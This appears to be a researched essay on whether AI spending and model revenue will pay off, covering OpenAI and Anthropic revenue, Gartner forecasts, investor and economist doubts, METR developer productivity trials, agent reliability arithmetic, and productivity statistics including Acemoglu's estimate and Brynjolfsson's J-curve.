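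The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that OpenAI told investors its third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50%, to $10 billion. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), relaying American reports, gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion. That is a loss of about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, which is very large by ordinary standards but down from $1.50 the quarter before. Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

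The latest news is worse. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Two months is a short period, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) mentions aggressive price cuts, which may partly explain the flat revenue. But Kharazian's data also show slow growth in October, when Ramp customers' spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, rose by only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

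Sales figures prove that customers pay for AI, which surveys can't, but they don't prove that customers profit from it. Ramp reports that the quarter of its customers that spent most on AI more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while revenue at those that spent nothing grew by 15%. AI may explain part of the difference, but fast-growing technology firms also have more money for AI and more interest in it. Kharazian describes the top 1% of spenders as largely venture-backed companies, so some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is probably money that investors gave to start-ups.

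### Who will spend the $4 trillion

In November 2026 Gartner forecast that worldwide AI spending would reach $4 trillion in 2027, up 47.5% in a year. Infrastructure makes up $2.4 trillion of the total, or 59%. Gartner attributes the growth in servers, the largest part, to the giant cloud companies and to newer firms that rent out AI computing. This spending does not rule out a trough, because these companies are buying ahead of demand they expect, and their orders reflect their own confidence rather than their customers' satisfaction. Gartner also says that servers are getting more expensive, so some of the increase buys no extra computing.

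The other $1.6 trillion or so, which includes software and services, is closer to what ordinary companies buy. Gartner's figures imply that this spending will grow by about 40%, which suggests that customers are not abandoning AI. But Gartner says part of the growth in software comes from suppliers adding AI to products they already sell, so a company's AI spending can rise without anyone there deciding to increase it.

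Gartner's forecast for generative AI models is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's revenue, which suggests caution with all these totals. Gartner expects spending on these models to grow 82% to $51 billion in 2027, which implies about $28 billion in 2026. Anthropic alone had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Either Gartner's category covers much less than what the model companies sell, or its estimate is badly out of date.

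### Whether the investment can pay for itself

The investors' doubt is easiest to follow as a sum. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, set it out in *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024):

1. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was heading for sales at a yearly rate of $150 billion.
2. Chips are about half the cost of an AI data centre, with the rest going on energy, buildings and backup power. Doubling gives $300 billion.
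3. The businesses that rent the computing need a profit as well, and Cahn assumed a 50% margin. Doubling again gives $600 billion, the revenue that final customers would have to supply.

Cahn assumed roughly $100 billion of AI revenue across the industry, which he thought generous, and found a $500 billion shortfall. He still expected overbuilding to help people building products by making computing cheap, though it would hurt investors.

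The sum has a weakness. Chips bought this year earn money for several years, so in any fast build-out the revenue will look small beside the purchases. Still, the hole has not closed. OpenAI and Anthropic together now sell at a rate of about $108 billion a year, roughly what Cahn allowed for everyone. But Gartner puts spending on AI servers at $528 billion in 2026, and doubling that twice gives $2.1 trillion. (This is somewhat too high, because a server contains more than AI chips.)

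Goldman Sachs also raised well-known doubts that same month in its report *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* Jim Covello, its head of global equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve to justify about $1 trillion of planned spending, and doubted that AI's costs would fall enough to make automation worthwhile. Others at the bank disagreed with him in the same report. By October 2025, Goldman strategists led by Peter Oppenheimer were arguing that technology shares were not yet in a bubble, mainly because strong profits had supported their rise.

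Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the average price its customers paid for a million tokens had dropped by 41% from its March 2026 peak, and Kharazian later reported a further 21% fall in a month. Lower prices weaken Covello's argument about customers but strengthen Cahn's about investors, because AI companies must sell far more tokens to keep revenue level.

In October 2026 Gartner (2026) made its own estimate, that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. That is an average of $1.7 trillion a year over five years. If spending continues at its current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of it could be exposed to impairment, meaning that owners might have to write down assets that are worth less than they paid. That money would not necessarily be lost, and an owner who earned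 a 5% return would miss Gartner's target without losing money. Still, Gartner doubts that buyers will get their money back, even though it forecasts $2.4 trillion of infrastructure spending in 2027.

### Ed Zitron's forecasts

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, goes further, arguing that the business cannot work at all. Supplying ordinary software to one more customer costs almost nothing, but every answer from a model uses expensive computing, so the heaviest users can cost the most. Zitron argued in *The Subprime AI Crisis* (September 2024) that AI companies were selling below cost and that products built on their models would become unaffordable once prices rose.

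AI has not crashed on the schedule Zitron predicted. In spring 2024 he gave it three quarters to prove itself before a crash. That period ended around the start of 2025, and both revenue and investment kept rising. In July 2024 he wrote that to survive more than two years, OpenAI would have to raise more money than any start-up in history and achieve breakthroughs that cut its costs and opened up new uses. OpenAI is still in business, but it did raise record sums, and its models did become much cheaper and more capable. Its survival therefore doesn't contradict his forecast, though he was wrong to think those conditions so unlikely.

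The predicted price shock hasn't happened either. Zitron could fairly answer that cutting prices while losing $10.9 billion in a quarter is exactly what he was complaining about. Anthropic's profitable second quarter is harder for him to explain, because it suggests that selling access to models can at least cover its operating costs, if only for three months.

### What the lab leaders say about a bubble

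Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a dinner in August 2025 that investors were overexcited and that someone would lose "a phenomenal amount of money", though he still called AI the most important development in a very long time. That November, he defended OpenAI's commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He predicted that its annual revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and said that taxpayers should not rescue AI companies that made bad decisions.

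Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that he was confident in the technology but thought some companies were making unwise bets on when the revenue would arrive. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and got $800 billion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that parts of the industry looked like a bubble, citing start-ups that raise billions before they have a product. Both tend to attribute the excess to other companies, but executives who are raising or spending enormous sums have little reason to invent this risk.

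A bubble in their sense differs from a trough of disillusionment. In a bubble, investors expect too much and pay more for shares or data centres than future profits will justify. Disillusionment concerns users' expectations, and either can happen without the other. Between 2000 and 2002 the Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value, yet the number of people using the internet kept growing.

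Disillusionment among customers can spread to investors, though, and vice versa. If disappointed customers cancel their contracts, the revenue in Cahn's and Gartner's calculations never arrives, and the data centres lose value. If investors lose patience first, AI companies may have to raise prices or close, which would give customers who were happy with cheap AI a reason to be disillusioned.

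## What experiments and economic statistics show about productivity

### Trials with software developers

To find out whether companies gain from the AI they pay for, researchers have to compare work done with AI to similar work done without it. They have done this most carefully for software developers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, for which METR recruited 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's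 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. This mistake matters beyond programming because most surveys of companies rely on the same kind of impression.

The slowdown itself is less general. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Their projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and they knew the code so well that an assistant had little to add. An earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite found a 56% speed-up, but the task was to build a very basic web server, which is easy for a model that has seen many examples. METR warned that its result might not hold for other work or later models.

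In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. But METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these numbers, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. If AI saves a developer 5% of the time on eight tasks and 60% on two others of the same length, the average saving is 16%, but the trial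 measures only 5% if the developer withholds those two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Those who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

Refusing to work without AI doesn't prove that AI saves time, because the first group also mistakenly believed that it had sped them up. But there is some direct evidence that the trial missed the tasks where AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour.

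Respondents to METR's May 2026 survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who knew about its first trial, gave the lowest estimates. That trial was under way in March 2025 and found a slowdown, though among different people, so the estimate of 2 should be discounted heavily.

Larger studies avoid the problem of refusals but use less useful measures. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, found in 2025 that companies using Cursor merged 39% more code changes after it made its agent the default. A developer can raise that count by splitting one change into two, which is why METR measured time on tasks defined in advance. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked AI adoption to both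 faster delivery and less stable software. If teams spend more time on repairs as a result, the net gain could be small.

AI slowed down some very experienced developers in early 2025. It probably speeds most developers up now, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Forecasts about agents

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. Karpathy wanted an agent that could work like an employee or an intern, but he said agents weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, were bad at operating a computer, and couldn't remember what people taught them. He expected solving these problems to take about ten years. He said coding agents had been little help on his latest project because they kept misreading unusual code and adding clutter. He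 called much of their output "slop".

He changed his mind about coding agents within weeks. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December, which he called the biggest change to his work in about two decades of programming. He also wrote that the agents still made subtle conceptual errors and overcomplicated things. In February he said that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. Willison (2026), another experienced programmer, thought that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had made many harder coding problems solvable.

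These are personal impressions, which METR's trial gives good reason to distrust. But Karpathy was a sceptic whose report contradicted his own forecast, and he is unlikely to have imagined a change as large as 20% to 80%. He did not withdraw his wider claim about agents as employees, and one of his complaints has held up well. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether models get better at a complex board game with practice, and concluded that they struggle to learn from experience.

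Gary Marcus made two forecasts that should be judged separately. At the start of 2025, he predicted that companies would hype agents all year, but that agents would stay unreliable outside narrow uses. This was mostly right for 2025. Most company deployments are still narrow in 2026, although coding is a very large exception.

Benchmark results have gone against his claim, which he declared confirmed in November 2024, that language models had reached diminishing returns. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In November 2026 Epoch scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The best score rose by 24 points in the 15 months after the GPT-5 launch, which was supposed to show a plateau, compared with 20 points in the 14 months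 before it.

Marcus was partly right. He had said that simply making models bigger would not be enough, and the labs did have to add reasoning. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, but by only 6 points a year among models that don't reason before answering. But readers who took him to mean that AI progress was about to stall were misled, since even the models that don't reason kept improving.

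Results from real work are more useful here than benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. In October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

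OpenAI sells agents and produced these estimates itself. Its researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, and they may have chosen differently in October than in March. If they assigned harder work as the models improved, the figures understate the progress. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 of AI a day, and that OpenAI still regards people as central to the work.

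In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the model abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to test.

### Why projects fail while models improve

OpenAI's success rates help to explain how both things can be true. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. If the attempt fails, the person has to do the task anyway. (The hour of checking is an assumption, and so is starting again from nothing.)

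- At a 23% success rate, the average time is 1 + 0.77 × 3, or about 3.3 hours. The agent wastes time.
- At 46%, it is about 2.6 hours, a saving of 13%.
- At 79%, it is about 1.6 hours, a saving of nearly half.

The agents' success rate doubled in seven months, but in this example that only turns a small loss into a small gain. A company that tried the agent in March would have been right to give up, and one that uses it in October for work like writing serving code, where its success rate is 25%, would still lose time.

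Long jobs make this worse, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 50 independent steps without an error only about 61% of the time. At 99.9%, it will do so about 95% of the time. Karpathy concluded from self-driving cars that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the start, and that each further "nine" of reliability takes about as much effort as the last. An agent's benchmark score can therefore rise a lot while the agent is still too unreliable for a bank to let it deal with customers unsupervised.

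Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that moving from an isolated task to a whole workflow requires costly integration with a firm's own systems, and that speeding up one step doesn't help much if the bottleneck is elsewhere. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to deliver software, halving the coding time cuts the total by only 15%. Reviewers may also become busier because they have more code to read.

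Some projects will have failed because companies bought bad products or picked work that AI does badly. But a high failure rate is weak evidence that the technology has stopped improving, particularly when companies are judging projects they built on last year's models.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, gave the best-known pessimistic estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of the economy those tasks make up, multiplied by the cost saving on each. Acemoglu filled in the numbers as follows:

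1. AI could affect about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would cut the labour cost of those tasks by about 27%. Labour is a little more than half of total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

That is the gain over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year estimate to 0.53%, arguing that the early experiments had studied easy tasks with clear right answers and that AI would save less on hard ones.

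The multiplication is correct, but all three inputs are old. The 19.9% comes from judgments made in 2023 about what language models could do. The 23% comes from a study of when computer vision could profitably replace people who inspect things by eye. The 27% comes from experiments in which people wrote documents or answered customers with the help of early chatbots. None of the three involved an agent that could work alone for hours. Because the inputs are multiplied together, doubling all three raises the result eightfold, to about 5.3% over ten years.

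Some revisions may go down, though. METR's first trial found that AI slowed its developers down, and a task that AI can do may still not be worth automating if someone has to check the result. Acemoglu also left out new products and scientific discoveries, which may be the bigger omission. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think AI already appears to be speeding up research. Their example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

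Other economists have made much higher estimates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years. Labour productivity is output per hour or per worker, and it can also rise because workers get more equipment, so the two forecasts aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is too large to be explained by definitions, and reflects disagreement about how much work AI will do.

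### What executives and national statistics show so far

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues, including the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia what AI had done at their own firms. The central banks of the first three countries helped recruit the executives, and those in the American and British panels were unpaid, so the sample is much better than those in most surveys of AI.

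About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported gain was about 0.29%, an approximate figure because executives chose between ranges and the economists assigned a number to each. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

The executives surveyed expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, with those in the United States expecting about 2.3%. That is more than Acemoglu predicts over ten years, though sales per employee is a looser measure than his. The panels have a good record of forecasting their own sales but much less practice at forecasting the effects of a new technology. Still, the executives are not disillusioned, and in Britain their expected gain rose from 1.5% to 1.9% during 2025, when talk of a trough was most intense.

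In a separate survey, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that the gains at American firms came mainly through innovation and demand and less through cutting costs. This is one reason why executives might be satisfied without saving money. They also found that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived, so it may be common for executives to overestimate the gains from AI, as the developers in METR's study did.

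National statistics are harder to interpret, because AI affects them through both spending on data centres and productivity gains from using AI. Building data centres adds to demand even if nobody uses them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the building boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the equipment is imported. Including the effect of the stock market boom brings the estimate to 0.6%. Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, also sees early signs of separate gains in productivity from using AI, but calls these "debatable and not large".

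American labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Chad Syverson's 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group. If the faster rate lasted a decade, GDP per person would be about 7% higher than at the old rate. But the acceleration began before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. Carollo and colleagues also think it mostly reflects older causes. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a few industries accounted for most of the gains and that AI adoption explained little of the change.

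Economists disagree about whether total factor productivity, a measure of efficiency, is rising. Ilian Mihov of INSEAD told 冯 (*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 2026) that the labour productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which by his calculation has fallen in 2026. Fortune (2026) also reported in May that the two measures were moving in opposite directions. But Syverson says that total factor productivity shows much the same pattern as labour productivity.

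### Brynjolfsson's J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist and probably the most prominent optimist in this debate, replies that one should expect weak numbers early on. He developed the argument, called the "productivity J-curve", with Syverson and Daniel Rock.

To get much out of a new general-purpose technology, a firm has to train people and redesign its work. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves five to this job. Output falls by about 5% while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity falls. The five are building something valuable, but statisticians don't count a better-organised company as output, as they would a new office. Later the five return to their old jobs, and output jumps as the firm benefits from the reorganisation. Measured productivity then rises too much, because the statistics leave out the asset that helped to produce the gain. Syverson says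 the first phase lasted well over a decade for some earlier technologies.

Furman described firms in similar terms in July 2026. He said some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, most haven't used it on any scale, and perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. Brynjolfsson was already more optimistic in February, when he said that productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and that the "harvest phase" was starting (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). One good year is limited evidence, and Mihov says labour productivity growth has since slowed.

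The J-curve can explain almost any national productivity figure. It attributes weak figures to firms' investment and strong figures to the returns on that investment, which can take more than ten years to appear. Testing the theory therefore requires more detailed data than national totals.

Soto and colleagues suggest comparing productivity in industries that are highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, with productivity in those that aren't, such as construction. If AI is raising productivity, the gap should widen. They already see stronger growth in the exposed industries, but the trends have been fairly steady over time, so AI may not be the cause. Syverson found that productivity growth had sped up more in industries that use more AI, but the link was weak enough to be chance. It looks much stronger without retail, where productivity growth sped up a lot despite little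 use of AI, but Syverson acknowledges that excluding an industry that doesn't fit the pattern is a risky way to find a result.

Following the same firms over several years would be more convincing. If the gains are only delayed, firms that adopted AI early and reorganised around it should see their productivity dip, then rise above that of similar firms that waited, and Furman's 10% should become 20% and then 40%. If AI is failing, early adopters will look no better than their competitors three or four years after spending money on training and redesign, and executives surveyed will keep postponing the gains they expect. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year, and executives forecast a 1.4% gain by about the end of 2028.
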